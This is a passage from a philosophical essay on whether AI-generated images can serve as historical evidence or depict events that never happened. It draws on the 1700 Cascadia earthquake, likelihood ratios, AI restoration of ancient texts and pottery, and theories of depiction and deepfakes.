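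The repaired objection seems right about seeing, but it does little damage to photographs as evidence. A historian who wants to know whether the brickwork broke doesn't need to know where the hotel is from the desk. (Yetter Chappell (2018) attacks Walton from the other side, arguing that it makes no difference whether beliefs come between viewer and object, so that we literally see through some paintings too.)

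### Boris Eldagsen's prize

In April 2023 the German artist Boris Eldagsen won the creative category of the Sony World Photography Award with *The Electrician*, which resembles a 1940s photograph of two women, one standing behind the other. He had made it with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and he refused the prize, stating "AI is not photography". According to Spaggiari (2025), in *Imagining Photography in the Age of AI*, the organisers first said they had corresponded with Eldagsen and believed that his entry met the rules. They then accused him of deception before partly retracting the accusation. They never hosted the debate he had wanted.

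Eldagsen was right that his picture was not a photograph. The two women in it never existed, so no light from them reached a sensor or film. The category's rules also allowed rayographs, which artists make by laying objects on light-sensitive paper. A rayograph of a key may look nothing like a snapshot, but the key's shadow produced it. Looking like a photograph is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being one.

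Spaggiari collected 3,223 Facebook comments on the affair and found that commenters most often used the same criterion as Eldagsen, which was how the picture was made. Others pointed to the warped fingers, a test that has become less reliable. One asked about a picture taken with a camera and then 90% altered. It is probably best to assess each part of such a picture separately, since light from the scene may have produced the face while software generated the background. Smartphones make this harder because they capture and edit images in a single process.

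### Lincoln in a funny hat

If photographs have a special status because they depend on their subjects and not on anyone's beliefs, some generated images seem to share that status. Magnus (2023), in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for a historically accurate portrait of Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat. The first output showed a recognisable Lincoln with something like a pom-pom on the back of his head.

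The face in the output was influenced by Lincoln's actual face, because the training pictures included photographs of him, and not by Magnus's beliefs about it. A chain of copies can preserve this dependence. In the 1890s *McClure's Magazine* printed a halftone of a photograph of a daguerreotype of the young Lincoln, and if the daguerreotype shows Lincoln mechanically, so does the halftone. The generator looks like one more link in such a chain, which would group its output with photographs rather than paintings.

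Magnus thinks this conclusion is wrong but hard to rebut, and rejects three replies:

- The output is merely a picture of Lincoln, as the face on a penny is. But many photographs are also pictures of their subjects in this sense, so this doesn't stop the output from depending on Lincoln mechanically. (What the output depicts is a separate question.)
- People's beliefs shape the output after all. Users often generate several images, choose one and revise it, but Magnus kept the first result. The engineers had beliefs too, but the ones that mattered were about algorithms and data, not about Lincoln.
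- The output does not really depend on Lincoln's face. Magnus answers that if Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the photographs in the training set would show it and the generated nose would look different. The training set probably includes paintings as well, but somebody could train a generator on photographs alone and the puzzle would remain.

The reply that Magnus accepts comes from a neglected passage in Walton's essay. Walton imagined a machine that detects light and prints a description of the scene. The printout doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the scene, but reading it is obviously not seeing the scene. Walton explained that people tend to make different mistakes when reading than when seeing. A reader can easily confuse a house with a horse or a hearse because the words are similar, whereas someone looking at a house is more likely to mistake it for a barn. People looking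 at photographs and paintings tend to make only the visual kind of mistake.

An image generator is roughly Walton's machine in reverse, and because it works from words, it is open to both kinds of error. When Magnus changed the name in the prompt to "Ehbruham Lynkon", the man in the output did not look much like Lincoln, though his hat was closer to Lincoln's. Magnus's earlier blog post, *AI can’t let me see Karl Marx*, reports that Midjourney reliably produced Marx's likeness when his name was spelled correctly. The prompt "karl marks" produced a street scene, a jar of ointment, a bird on a door knob and a scruffy man in glasses. Magnus concludes that generated images are less transparent than photographs.

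These are early examples. A current product that rewrites prompts with a language model would probably correct "Ehbruham Lynkon" before the generator ran, though it could still confuse Lincoln the president with Lincoln the city. More seriously, the reply seems to depend on how the user makes the request. Some generators accept a picture as a prompt, so the user has no name to misspell, but their outputs are no better as records of Lincoln.

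Magnus concedes another difference that seems more important for history. Nobody can match the pixels of the output to points on Lincoln's face at a particular time. A photograph depends on how its subject looked at one moment, while the generated face depends on how Lincoln looked across many pictures. If he had frowned on a certain afternoon in 1861, a photograph taken then would show the frown, but the generated portrait would almost certainly be unchanged. An output can therefore carry information about a much-photographed person's face without carrying any about what that person did on a given day.

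### Putting numbers on evidence

A standard way to measure evidence makes these differences easier to compare. Let $H$ be a claim about the past and $E$ something that has turned up. The strength of $E$ as evidence for $H$ is the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The numerator is the probability of finding $E$ if the claim $H$ is true, and the denominator is the probability of finding it if $H$ is false. Multiplying the odds on $H$ before finding $E$ by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The probabilities in the examples below are illustrative.

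Suppose you think the odds are 1 to 20 that the Nisqually earthquake broke the brickwork of a particular hotel, and then a photograph of the damage appears. The chance of such a photograph appearing might be 0.6 if the damage was real and 0.003 if it wasn't, since somebody would have had to fake or mislabel a picture. The photograph is therefore 200 times as likely to appear if the damage was real, which raises the odds to 10 to 1 in favour, or a probability of about 91%.

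Now suppose that anyone can make an equally convincing picture in three seconds, and that this raises the chance of seeing one when there was no damage from 0.003 to 0.1. The ratio falls to 6 and the probability to about 23%. The photograph may be as good a trace as before, but a viewer who can't distinguish it from a fake learns much less from it.

*Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), by the philosopher Regina Rini, raises this worry about recordings in general. As Magnus explains, Rini starts from the idea that people believe what a photograph shows unless they have a reason not to, and that they can learn things from it that the photographer didn't know. A painting can pass on only what the painter knew, and viewers must rely on the painter's skill and honesty. If any apparent photograph might be a fabrication, viewers must rely on the honesty of whoever presents it, and Rini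 suggests that photographs may already have been reduced to "mere testimonial knowledge". Her main concern is audio and video, because people have a reason to be truthful when a recording might contradict them. A society that stopped trusting recordings would also lose this check on what witnesses say.

Magnus objects that default trust doesn't show that a picture is a trace. People sensibly trust official blueprints by default, although a blueprint passes on a drafter's beliefs. Someone who has to be told that a picture is a photograph doesn't then have to be told what it shows. The viewer can also investigate where the picture came from. In the example, finding the photographer and the original file would bring the 0.1 back down toward 0.003. This answers Rini's point about what photographs are, but it doesn't help the many people who will see a picture online and never check.

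The slideshow of the invented Cascadia earthquake is a simpler case. Let $H$ be the claim that a magnitude 9.1 earthquake struck the Pacific Northwest in 2001, and let $E$ be the fact that a generator, given a prompt about the disaster, produced a convincing picture of a ruined coastal town. The chance of $E$ is perhaps 0.9 whether or not the earthquake happened, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Sharpening the picture or generating a hundred more would not change the ratio.

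The ratio is arguably not exactly 1 for every feature of the pictures. If the earthquake had been real, photographs of it would have entered the training data, and the same broken bridge might appear in many outputs from different seeds. A user who noticed that would have a reason to look for the bridge. A single plausible ruin gives no such reason. If anything, the slideshow's existence counts slightly against the earthquake, because survivors of a real one would have had their own photographs to post.

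The ratio also depends on the claim. Suppose a generator gives Lincoln a beard when the prompt mentions only his name. The chance of that might be 0.95 if he usually wore a beard in photographs and 0.1 if he didn't, for a ratio of 9.5. The pom-pom is no evidence about Lincoln's hats, because the prompt specified a funny hat and would have specified one whatever he wore.

### How researchers established the 1700 earthquake

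No photograph exists of the great Cascadia earthquake of 1700, but researchers have inferred from traces on both sides of the Pacific that it struck at about nine in the evening on 26 January.

On the American side, the earthquake lowered parts of the coast by one to two metres, and salt water flooded the forests there. Dead trunks still stand in these "ghost forests". The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network explains that the trees grew wide rings until they died. A slow rise in sea level would have weakened them first, so the wide rings suggest that the land dropped suddenly.

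At the Salmon River estuary in Oregon, US Geological Survey scientists analysed more than 200 sediment cores. The cores contain marsh peat at the bottom, then sand, then tidal silt. The marsh sank by more than a metre, a tsunami carried sand several kilometres inland from the dunes, beach and channel, and silt then buried it all. In the team's computer models, only earthquakes that lowered the land by at least 0.9 metres could produce the wave, about eight metres high, needed to leave so much sand.

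Researchers could not date the event exactly from these traces. Radiocarbon and early tree-ring work placed it within a decade or two of 1700, but did not show whether it was one giant earthquake or a series of smaller ones over several years.

The date came from Japan, where the sea flooded places along nearly 1,000 kilometres of the Pacific coast in January 1700. *The Orphan Tsunami of 1700* (Atwater, Musumi-Rokkaku and colleagues, 2015) reproduces accounts by samurai, merchants and peasants. One merchant family wrote in its notebook that no earthquake had occurred. The headman of the village of Miho also noted the lack of an earthquake, and he sent the old and the young to a shrine on high ground. According to Scientific American's *Thunderbird and the Orphan Tsunami* (2016), he counted seven waves and never learned what had caused them.

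*Time and size of a giant earthquake in Cascadia* (Satake, Shimazaki and two co-authors, 1996) found the source of the flooding in Japan mostly by elimination. A storm was unlikely because the water rose to similar heights at distant places, the weather in central Japan was sunny or cloudy, and typhoons come between August and October. Japanese records mention no local earthquake that day, and South American records list other large earthquakes from the period but none on that date. Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East, has no written record or geological evidence of one, and a wave from there would have shrunk as it moved down the Japanese coast. An Alaskan earthquake would have sent most of its energy elsewhere, so it would have needed a magnitude of about 9.3 or 9.4 to flood Japan, and nobody had found traces of such an event. Cascadia did have traces of a great earthquake at about the right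 time.

The first waves reached Japan around midnight on 27 January, Japanese time. A tsunami takes about ten hours to cross from Cascadia, so the earthquake struck at about nine in the evening on 26 January, Cascadia time. To estimate its size, the team simulated the tsunami's journey over the real seabed. A magnitude 8 earthquake produced a wave of only 0.3 metres in Japan, and a magnitude 9 produced one of two metres. The written accounts imply heights of two to three metres.

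This explanation carried a risky prediction, that the trees on the American coast had died in one particular winter. Later tree-ring dating at four estuaries put the deaths between August 1699 and May 1700. *Tree-ring evidence for an A.D. 1700 Cascadia earthquake* reports that some trees survived the flooding and lived into the 1990s, with the damage visible in their rings. The match was impressive because the earlier dating had left a window of roughly 30 years. The chance that the trees had died in that particular winter was about 1 in 30 if the Japanese flood came from somewhere else, and close to 1 if it came from Cascadia. This clue alone therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 30.

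It is still unsettled whether the fault broke in one earthquake or several. *Was the January 26th, 1700 Cascadia Earthquake Part of a Rupture Sequence?* models tens of thousands of possible ruptures and finds that the January earthquake could have been one of several, breaking only about 400 kilometres of the fault that night. *Combining multisite tsunami and deformation modeling to constrain slip distributions* (Small, Melgar and colleagues, 2025) finds that some sequences of three or four ruptures can match the observations, but that a single long rupture fits the geological evidence better.

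The simulated waves helped to establish the magnitude of the 1700 earthquake, although they are no more traces of it than a generated view of the flood would be. They were useful because they depend on the shape of the seabed and the physics of water, and researchers could compare them with heights recorded in Japan.

### Broken pots and missing words

Generative models built and tested for the purpose can help in a similar way. Khosrowi and Finn's *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?* discusses IberianVoxel, a system that completes three-dimensional models of broken Iberian pottery. One of its two networks generates shapes, and the other is trained to distinguish them from scans of real pots, which pushes the first toward shapes that could pass as real. Archaeologists judged the style of the completed pots to be correct and rated them between "Good" and "Very Good". This is encouraging,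 but a completed pot in the correct style may still differ from the original.

Khosrowi and Finn therefore imagine a better system, AlphaPot, which has accurately restored many test pots whose original shapes are known. It now restores a pot whose missing pieces nobody has found. They ask whether the result is evidence of how the pot looked or only a hypothesis that needs evidence. They think it settles little to say that the result can raise the probability of a claim. They want to know whether archaeologists can use the result alongside what they already rely on, such as a similar intact pot from the same layer or the judgement of an expert.

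Sceptics about computer simulation argue that its results are predictions and not new evidence, because a simulation works out the consequences of assumptions and measurements that people already have. An ideal reasoner, they say, would already know those consequences. The same argument would apply to generated images. The philosopher Wendy Parker takes a middle position, that a simulation can provide higher-order evidence, which is evidence that other evidence for a claim exists. Khosrowi and Finn argue that AlphaPot's restorations would at least do this. An archaeologist who has never studied the thousands of scans would learn from the restoration that the scans support a certain shape.

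They also suggest, more boldly, that such systems might produce what they call synthetic evidence. Climate modellers begin with known equations, but nobody has equations for the "grammar" of Iberian pottery. The system has to extract the patterns from the scans, and some of those patterns may be too subtle or too spread out for people to find. Its output would then be new even to experts who had all the same scans, because they could not draw the same inference.

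The obvious objection is that the information was in the scans from the start, so the output is still only higher-order evidence. Khosrowi and Finn reply that a pattern comes into existence only when someone or something extracts it. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett in support, but his paper fits their reply poorly. *Real Patterns* (1991) counts a pattern as real if a more compact description of the data exists, whether or not anyone could find it. The word "synthetic" may not matter much in practice, because a restoration that experts could not have produced, from a system with a good record, is useful to them on either view of patterns.

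Researchers have tested how accurately AI restores damaged inscriptions. *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) presents Google DeepMind's Ithaca, which fills gaps in ancient Greek inscriptions. On text that the researchers had hidden, Ithaca was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for historians working alone and 72% for historians using Ithaca. Its successor for Latin, Aeneas (2025), had the correct restoration among its top 20 suggestions 73% of the time for gaps of up to ten characters. Aeneas also retrieves similar inscriptions for the historian to compare.

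A historian can use scores like these to estimate a likelihood ratio. Suppose a word is missing from an Athenian decree, the historian thinks there is a 25% chance that it was "council", and the system proposes "council". Suppose also that the system proposes "council" 62% of the time when that is the correct word, using Ithaca's overall score as a rough guide, and 2% of the time when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 62/2, or 31, which raises the probability from 25% to about 91%.

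The result depends heavily on the 2%. "Council" is a stock word in Athenian decrees, and a system that favours common wording might propose it in 20% of the gaps where another word belongs. The ratio would then be about 3 and the probability about 50%. Such a system will also seldom propose an unusual phrase, which is a problem for a historian hoping to find one.

The historian may also count the same evidence twice. The initial odds probably rest on other decrees with similar wording, and the system may have been trained on those same decrees. Multiplying the initial odds by the full ratio would then overstate the support for the restoration. Aeneas retrieves inscriptions for comparison, which helps the historian see which ones might support the restoration and whether they are already familiar.

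Khosrowi and Finn limit their argument to uses like these, and warn of "low-cost bogus AI-driven science" in projects such as chatbots that speak for people of the past. Unlike the Cascadia slideshow, the restorations start from a surviving piece of the object, and researchers can test the system by hiding answers they already know. A generated view of the winter village at Pachena Bay has neither advantage at present, but researchers could develop a test for it. They could train a model on excavated villages, hide the number of houses in some of them and see how well it predicted the number from what was left.

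## Whether a picture can depict an event that never happened

The Cascadia slideshow is no evidence of an earthquake, but most people would still call it a set of pictures of one. This is puzzling, because there was no earthquake for the pictures to be of. Three claims, each plausible by itself, produce the puzzle:

1. Depiction is a relation between a picture and whatever it depicts.
2. A relation can hold only between things that exist.
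3. Some pictures depict things that don't exist.

The first two imply that everything a picture depicts exists, which contradicts the third. (An event exists, in this sense, if it happens at some time. The 1700 earthquake ended long ago, but it did happen, so a picture can stand in a relation to it.)

In *Intentionality and Inexistence*, the philosopher Ben Blumson discusses a version of this puzzle that concerns resemblance. One of his examples is Vulcan, a planet astronomers once proposed to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit. There are pictures of Vulcan, and the people who made them while they believed in the planet were not making fiction. Blumson also points out that a picture can depict a horse without depicting any particular horse, though it is hard to see how anything could be related to a horse that is no particular horse. He adds that if the police are badly misinformed,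 their wanted poster may give a blond, clean-shaven man dark hair and a beard, yet it is still a picture of him.

### An official at a press conference

Suppose one of the press conference images in the Cascadia series shows a man in a dark jacket speaking into a row of microphones, with a collapsed building behind him. Philosophers have proposed several solutions to the puzzle, and each gives a different account of this image.

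The American philosopher Nelson Goodman rejected the first claim. He thought that "picture of Pickwick" and "represents a unicorn" were "unbreakable one-place predicates", which classify a picture without relating it to anything. Blumson compares them to "weather-beaten", which describes a wall's condition rather than a beating by the weather. On this view, the image is an earthquake-picture, as a chair may be a kitchen-chair, and it makes no sense to ask which earthquake it is a picture of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) explains that Goodman could still tell centaur-pictures from unicorn-pictures, although neither kind stands for anything real.

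Blumson objects that this gets the explanation backwards. A picture of Pegasus surely counts as a Pegasus-picture because of what it represents, so the label can't explain why it represents Pegasus. The difficulty is worse for the press conference, because we need to explain why the image is a Great-Cascadia-Earthquake-picture and not a Nisqually-earthquake-picture. Goodman held that what a picture stands for depends only on the colours on its surface and the conventions of a system of pictures. The colours would be the same in either case, so the conventions would have to distinguish them, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he never gave an example of a convention that links pictures to what they stand for.

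Robert Hopkins proposes that depiction works through *experienced* resemblance. If you look at a round coin from an angle and trace its edge on a pane of glass, you draw an ellipse, which is the coin's outline shape from where you stand. On his account, someone looking at the picture of the press conference experiences patches of it as resembling, in outline shape, a man behind microphones. People can have experiences of things that aren't there, so the man need not exist.

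Blumson finds two problems with this. First, the image can't really resemble a man who doesn't exist, so viewers have a mistaken experience even when the light is perfect and they know he was never there. Second, the puzzle remains, because someone who hallucinates an apple also seems to be related to something that doesn't exist. Explaining pictures by such experiences is no more helpful than explaining hallucinations by pictures in the head.

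The first of these problems may be smaller than it looks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Hyman points out that "Socrates resembles a satyr" describes Socrates without comparing him to any particular satyr. Similarly, it can be true that the image looks like a man at a press conference even if it doesn't look like any particular man. But this reply works only when a picture shows a kind of thing, and the slideshow's title purports to name one particular earthquake.

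A third group of philosophers gives up the second claim and accepts objects that don't exist, an idea associated with Alexius Meinong. They can say that the image depicts the Great Cascadia Earthquake of 2001, a non-existent earthquake with a magnitude of 9.1. This also solves the puzzle about hallucinated apples. But "there are things that don't exist" sounds like a contradiction, so defenders have to distinguish what there is from what exists, which Blumson calls a distinction without a difference. He also raises the case of a portrait that gives him three heads, which can't be a picture of a non-existent three-headed man because it is a picture of Blumson.

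There also seem to be too many non-existent earthquakes for an image to depict one in particular. If there is one with twelve reporters at the press conference, there is presumably another with thirteen, and a tightly cropped image could show either. A Meinongian could reply that the image depicts an incomplete earthquake, with only the features the image gives it. But then the next image in the slideshow would depict a different earthquake, because it gives its earthquake different features.

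A simpler idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Saul Kripke, is that fictional characters exist as abstract things. If the same is true of fictional events, the maker of the slideshow really created an earthquake in March 2023, in the sense that Arthur Conan Doyle created Sherlock Holmes. But an abstract earthquake can't knock down a building, so defenders of this view must say that it does so only in the story.

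Blumson himself rejects the third claim. He thinks that pictures primarily depict states of affairs, such as *Lisa's smiling* in the case of the Mona Lisa. A state of affairs can exist without obtaining, or being a fact. The Eiffel Tower's being in Paris obtains and its being in New York does not, but both exist, so a picture can depict either. On this view, the press conference image depicts the state of affairs of a man's speaking in front of a collapsed building. The wanted poster likewise depicts the criminal's having a beard, and the picture of a horse depicts some horse or other's grazing.

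Critics can ask how there could be a state of affairs of Santa's wearing a red coat if there is no Santa to be part of it. Blumson answers by appealing to possible worlds, and where necessary he accepts merely possible individuals as parts of states of affairs. Those who reject Meinong's nonexistent objects may also object to merely possible individuals. Blumson still thinks his position is an improvement, because "this state of affairs exists" and "this state of affairs obtains" don't seem to mean the same thing, whereas "there is a Santa" and "Santa exists" do.

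Kendall Walton treats pictures as props in games of make-believe. A child can pretend that a stump is a bear when there is no bear. Similarly, someone looking at the press conference image imagines seeing an official, and imagines that looking at the image *is* looking at him. This account suits the solar-storm series, which its maker called a "what-if". It would also make a slideshow's title something like a rule of the game, that players should imagine this is the West Coast in 2001. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that make-believe doesn't explain how the shapes on a surface limit what people should imagine. Children can agree that a stump is a ship, but nobody can easily see the man in the dark jacket as a ship. Walton also faces a version of the hallucinated apple problem, since imagining an earthquake that never happened seems as puzzling as depicting one.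 He could answer that people imagine *that* an earthquake happened, but then he would be relying on something very like Blumson's states of affairs.

Blumson's answer seems the most useful for generated images because it treats invented, unspecified and misrepresented things in the same way. Its most doubtful part, its use of merely possible individuals, is largely unnecessary for the slideshow.

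### Where the year 2001 comes from

A picture has general content if it shows something of a certain kind, such as an unspecified official, and singular content if it shows a particular official. The distinction doesn't depend on how detailed the picture is. A painting of a tavern can show every button on a drinker's coat without depicting a particular person.

The press conference image is very detailed, but its content appears to be entirely general. The jacket and picture quality may suggest the years around 2000, but would fit 1999 or 2003 equally well. The rubble could be from the Nisqually earthquake or from one in California. A banner behind the speaker reading "Cascadia 2001" would be a caption within the image, identifying the event only to viewers who could read it.

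Nothing in the pixels connects the image to the rest of the series either. Suppose another image shows a grey-haired official inspecting a flooded street, and the man at the microphones is also grey-haired. If a user generated the two images from separate prompts and seeds, nothing about the pixels makes them pictures of the same man, or makes the earthquake that flooded the street the one that brought down the building.

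A little logic shows what the title and the sequence add. Let $A(e)$ mean that an earthquake $e$ flooded a street like the one in the first image, and $B(e)$ that $e$ brought down a building like the one in the second. Two unconnected images give

$$\exists e\,A(e) \quad\text{and}\quad \exists e\,B(e)$$

which say that some earthquake did the one thing and some earthquake did the other. Both could easily be true, of different earthquakes in different countries. Now let $C(e)$ mean that $e$ struck Cascadia in 2001 with a magnitude of 9.1. The slideshow as a whole gives

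$$\exists e\,\big(C(e) \wedge A(e) \wedge B(e)\big)$$

The title supplies the condition $C$, and presenting the images as one series puts everything inside the same brackets. This statement is false because no earthquake satisfies $C$.

The formula also makes the original puzzle less troublesome. The place and year it mentions both exist, so it can describe a situation that never occurred without needing a non-existent earthquake as a component. But if two people independently invented a magnitude 9.1 Cascadia earthquake of 2001 with the same features, the formula would not distinguish their inventions. Someone who feels sure that these are two different earthquakes has a reason to prefer Kripke's abstract things, which can differ in who made them.

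*Tsunami images test truth after Russian earthquake* (Elmas, 2025) reports dozens of fake or miscaptioned videos that circulated after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off the far east of Russia in July 2025. The videos supposedly showed tsunamis hitting Russia, Japan and Hawaii, but some were AI-generated and others were footage of earlier disasters. A caption reading "Hawaii" on the old footage misidentified its subject, the water that was in front of the camera. A generated wave may have had no particular subject until somebody added that caption.

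This fits what the philosopher Enrico Terrone calls the standard view, that a picture makes us think of a particular thing through both its appearance and its history. Viewers learn from the history what standpoint they are seeing the scene from, and can then use the appearance to single out individuals in it. The old footage came from a camera on some shore, but the press conference image came from a prompt and some static in 2023, so its history includes no standpoint in front of a man with microphones.

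A famous face can give an image singular content without a caption. Most viewers of the solar-storm series would recognise the serious-looking man at the White House as Barack Obama. The caption that Xiang quotes adds that he "addresses the nation the evening of July 17th" about preparations to protect the power grid. Without the caption, the image could illustrate any bad news of his presidency. So a single image can be about a particular man and building while having only general content about the event.

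### Phantom objects

Wasielewski (2025), in *What Do AI-Generated Images Want?*, gives a reason to think that the way generators work prevents their images from being about anything in particular. She argues that generated images are "fundamentally abstract", however realistic they look. A generator derives them from relationships in an enormous mass of pictures and texts, so she regards them as "inherently collective rather than singular", and calls the things in them "phantom objects" because they are not based on any individual object. She contrasts them with the conclusions of a large medical study, which are also statistical, but which a researcher can check against individual patients, whereas nobody can trace a generated image back to individual cases.

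Her evidence includes two images she made with Midjourney. In 2024 she asked for a school classroom with a hotel bed in the middle. The bed had bright blue sheets and multicoloured pillows, more like a child's bed than a hotel's. She attributes this to the strong association between classrooms and childhood. In 2025 she asked for trick-or-treaters in Christmas costumes, and one child wore a reindeer suit with orange fur, apparently because orange is the colour of Halloween. In her view, these mixtures show that the collective data can't be kept out of any single image.

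The examples do support a claim about where the details come from. But the orange suit is as specific as a brown one would have been, and a person could have painted it. A picture's sources are separate from its subject. A novelist may build a character out of forty acquaintances without the character being any of them. A police artist may assemble a suspect's face from a stock of standard noses and chins, and the sketch still depicts the suspect, not the people who modelled for the noses.

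Wasielewski is right about the default case. Unless someone supplies a name, a caption or a recognisable likeness, the man at the microphones is generally no one in particular. The same is true of the drinker in the tavern, at least if the painter invented him, so phantom objects are much older than image generators. The portrait of Obama is hard to reconcile with the claim that generated images can have only general content, even though its pixels come from the same statistical process as the orange fur.

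(Someone could go further and say that generated images depict nothing at all, not even some official or other. Masotti (2026), in *Depiction and synthetic images*, considers this option and concludes that it has counterintuitive implications, including for ethics. It would be strange to tell people who complained about a degrading generated picture of themselves that it did not depict them.)

Image generators have made it more common for a picture with general content to look like one with singular content. People have learned to expect a sharp, badly framed snapshot of a man at a press conference to show a real man at a real press conference. A painting of a drinker in a tavern doesn't create that expectation.

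### Napoleon's mother

Napoleon's coronation as emperor took place at Notre-Dame in Paris on 2 December 1804. His mother, Letizia, was not there. Jacques-Louis David's enormous painting of the ceremony, finished a few years later, shows her sitting in the middle, looking on from a box.

David's painting shows something that never happened, Letizia's watching the coronation, but nobody would say that he invented the coronation. To explain the difference it helps to use a distinction drawn by the philosopher Gabriel Greenberg, between a picture's content and its target. The content is what the picture shows, including any particular people and things. The target is the scene that the picture is supposed to get right. A picture is accurate if its content holds at its target:

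$$\text{accurate}(P) \iff \text{content}(P)\ \text{holds at}\ \text{target}(P)$$

Greenberg argues that a picture's content can't be worked out from its target, the scene it is meant to show, or its target from its content. In one example, an artist who once saw a particular cube in a garden sits down to draw an empty desk, hallucinates the cube on it, and draws the cube there. Her drawing is of that cube, which isn't in the scene she was trying to draw, so what a drawing is of can't simply be whatever is visible in its target. In another version, she sits in a forest, hallucinates yesterday's view of the cube on a desk, and draws that. Her drawing might match, line for line, one she had made at the desk itself. The two drawings would have the same content, but only the one made at the desk would be accurate, because the other was supposed to show the forest.

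Letizia is like the cube on the empty desk. She existed and is part of the painting's singular content, but she is missing from its target, Notre-Dame on 2 December 1804. The painting therefore misrepresents a real event. One could list its errors by comparing it with what happened, and if one corrected them all, it would still be a picture of the coronation.

That procedure doesn't work for the Great Cascadia Earthquake, because correcting a picture of it would mean removing the earthquake. Whether the slideshow makes a mistake, and what kind, depends on its target.

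If someone offers the press conference image as a view of the Pacific Northwest in 2001, its target is a real place at a real time, and it is inaccurate. It misrepresents the coast, the towns and the year, though it can't misrepresent the earthquake, which never happened. A false record of an invented event therefore also misrepresents something real, which may be why people object to fake disasters set where they live.

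If someone offers it as an answer to the question of what a magnitude 9.1 earthquake would have done in 2001, the target is not a real scene. It isn't a single imaginary scene either, because the question leaves open what the officials would have worn. Greenberg treats the target in such cases as a set $S$ of possible scenes, and counts a picture as accurate if its content holds at one or more of them:

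$$\text{accurate}(P) \iff \exists s \in S:\ \text{content}(P)\ \text{holds at}\ s$$

This rule is sensible for an architect's drawing of a planned extension, which shows sunlight falling at an angle nobody specified. It is also lenient, because the image of the press conference would pass if there was any way for the earthquake to have led to such a scene. Passing is therefore very weak evidence of what an earthquake would probably have done. An image in which a magnitude 9.1 earthquake left every old brick building on the coast undamaged might still fail.

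The target might also be a scenario that the slideshow itself creates. In that case the images are automatically accurate, just as an author can't be wrong about the colour of a new character's hair.

The solar-storm series is harder to classify. Its maker, whom Xiang quotes, explained that the premise is the real eruption of July 2012 happening a few days earlier and striking the Earth a glancing blow. One can read this as a story about that very eruption with its date and direction changed, just as one might wonder what would have followed if Napoleon's mother had gone to the coronation. On this reading, the series has singular content about a real eruption, and only the consequences are invented. One can also read the eruption in the series as a second, invented one modelled on the real one. An image of a green sky over London could not settle which reading is right, but the maker's phrase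 "with it occurring a few days earlier" favours the first.

### Depicting and asserting

A picture can depict something without anyone asserting it, that is, putting it forward as true. An architect's drawing of a house with a new wing is not false just because the wing doesn't exist. It would become part of a falsehood if an estate agent used it to advertise the house as it stands today. The same is true of sentences. "An earthquake destroyed the town" is a lie in a news report if the reporter knows that nothing happened, but not in a novel.

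Xiang also describes a Reddit post titled "Staging the Moon Landing, 1969", for which a user called Jordan Rhone made four grainy images of a film crew at work on a fake Moon landing. A commenter wrote that Midjourney would fuel conspiracy theories, and Rhone replied that the aim was to mock the people who believe them. Neither disputed what the images showed. Rhone used them to make fun of a claim, but a believer could post the same images as leaked evidence for it.

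VERA Files' *FACT CHECK* (2025) traced a video of a huge wave to a YouTube channel that had published it in 2024 with a notice saying that it was altered or synthetic. People later posted it on Facebook and TikTok as a tsunami that had hit Northern California after a magnitude 7.0 earthquake. The earthquake was real and struck on 5 December 2024, but it caused no tsunami. The later posts gave the wave a place and a date and claimed that it was real, without needing to change the video.

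A picture of an invented event generally misleads only when someone presents it as a record, but posting it without a label can be enough to do that. In March 2023 Eliot Higgins, a co-founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, posted generated images of Donald Trump's arrest without an explicit label, and Xiang reports that many people believed the arrest had happened. Higgins later described the images as a casual demonstration of how good and bad Midjourney was at real scenes. He may not have asserted anything, but he put pictures that looked like news photographs where people look for news, and many viewers reasonably took that as an assertion.

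Pierini (2023), in *Deepfakes and depiction*, offers an explanation for this. A photograph is correctly understood as a view of the scene that the camera recorded, whatever the photographer wanted it to show. A deepfake, on Pierini's account, works more like a drawing, and communicates only what its maker uses it to communicate. Viewers who can't tell whether an image is a photograph or a deepfake don't know which way to read it. Someone who reads the arrest images as drawings will wonder what Higgins meant by them, while someone who reads them as photographs will believe that the arrest happened.

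## What decides what a generated image depicts

People saw Donald Trump in Eliot Higgins's images of Trump's arrest, whether they took them for photographs or for something closer to drawings. That isn't enough to make the images pictures of Trump, because people can see things in surfaces that don't depict them. The British philosopher Richard Wollheim therefore divided depiction into two parts, and many later theories keep some version of both.

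He called one part seeing-in. A person looking at a landscape painting is aware of the marked canvas and also sees, say, a tree in front of a hill. The same experience can come from a stain on a wall, which isn't a picture, or from a picture of something else. Newall, in *Pictures and the Standard of Correctness*, mentions a portrait by Pontormo in which he can see a friend's face, although the sitter was a Florentine nobleman.

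Wollheim used a standard of correctness to rule out the stain and the friend, and he thought the maker's intention sets that standard. In Newall's summary of the theory, a surface $X$ depicts a thing $Y$ if and only if viewers can see $Y$ in $X$ and the maker of $X$ intends them to. This rules out the friend because Pontormo intended viewers to see the nobleman, and it rules out the stain because nobody intended viewers to see anything in it.

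The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. He argued that the trail doesn't depict Churchill, because the ant had no intention of drawing him and only the likeness connects the trail to him. Ben Blumson, who defends an intentional theory in *Depiction and Intention*, agrees that likeness isn't enough. If the ant happened to trace the words "Churchill wins", the words would mean something in English, but the ant wouldn't have told anyone that Churchill won.

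A generator that produces Churchill's face is in a somewhat different position from the ant, because photographs of Churchill helped set its parameters and his name is usually in the prompt. Much of the disagreement about generated images is about how much these two connections matter.

It also helps to ask what a standard of correctness has to settle. Terrone, in *The Standard of Correctness and the Ontology of Depiction*, separates four matters:

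- The kind of thing. Some art historians saw a sleeping dog at a saint's feet in a sixteenth-century engraving, but the animal is a lamb.
- The individual. Holbein's portrait is of Henry VIII, even if a viewer who has watched too many old films sees the actor Charles Laughton.
- The standpoint, meaning the place and time of the scene and whether it belongs to the actual world or a fictional one.
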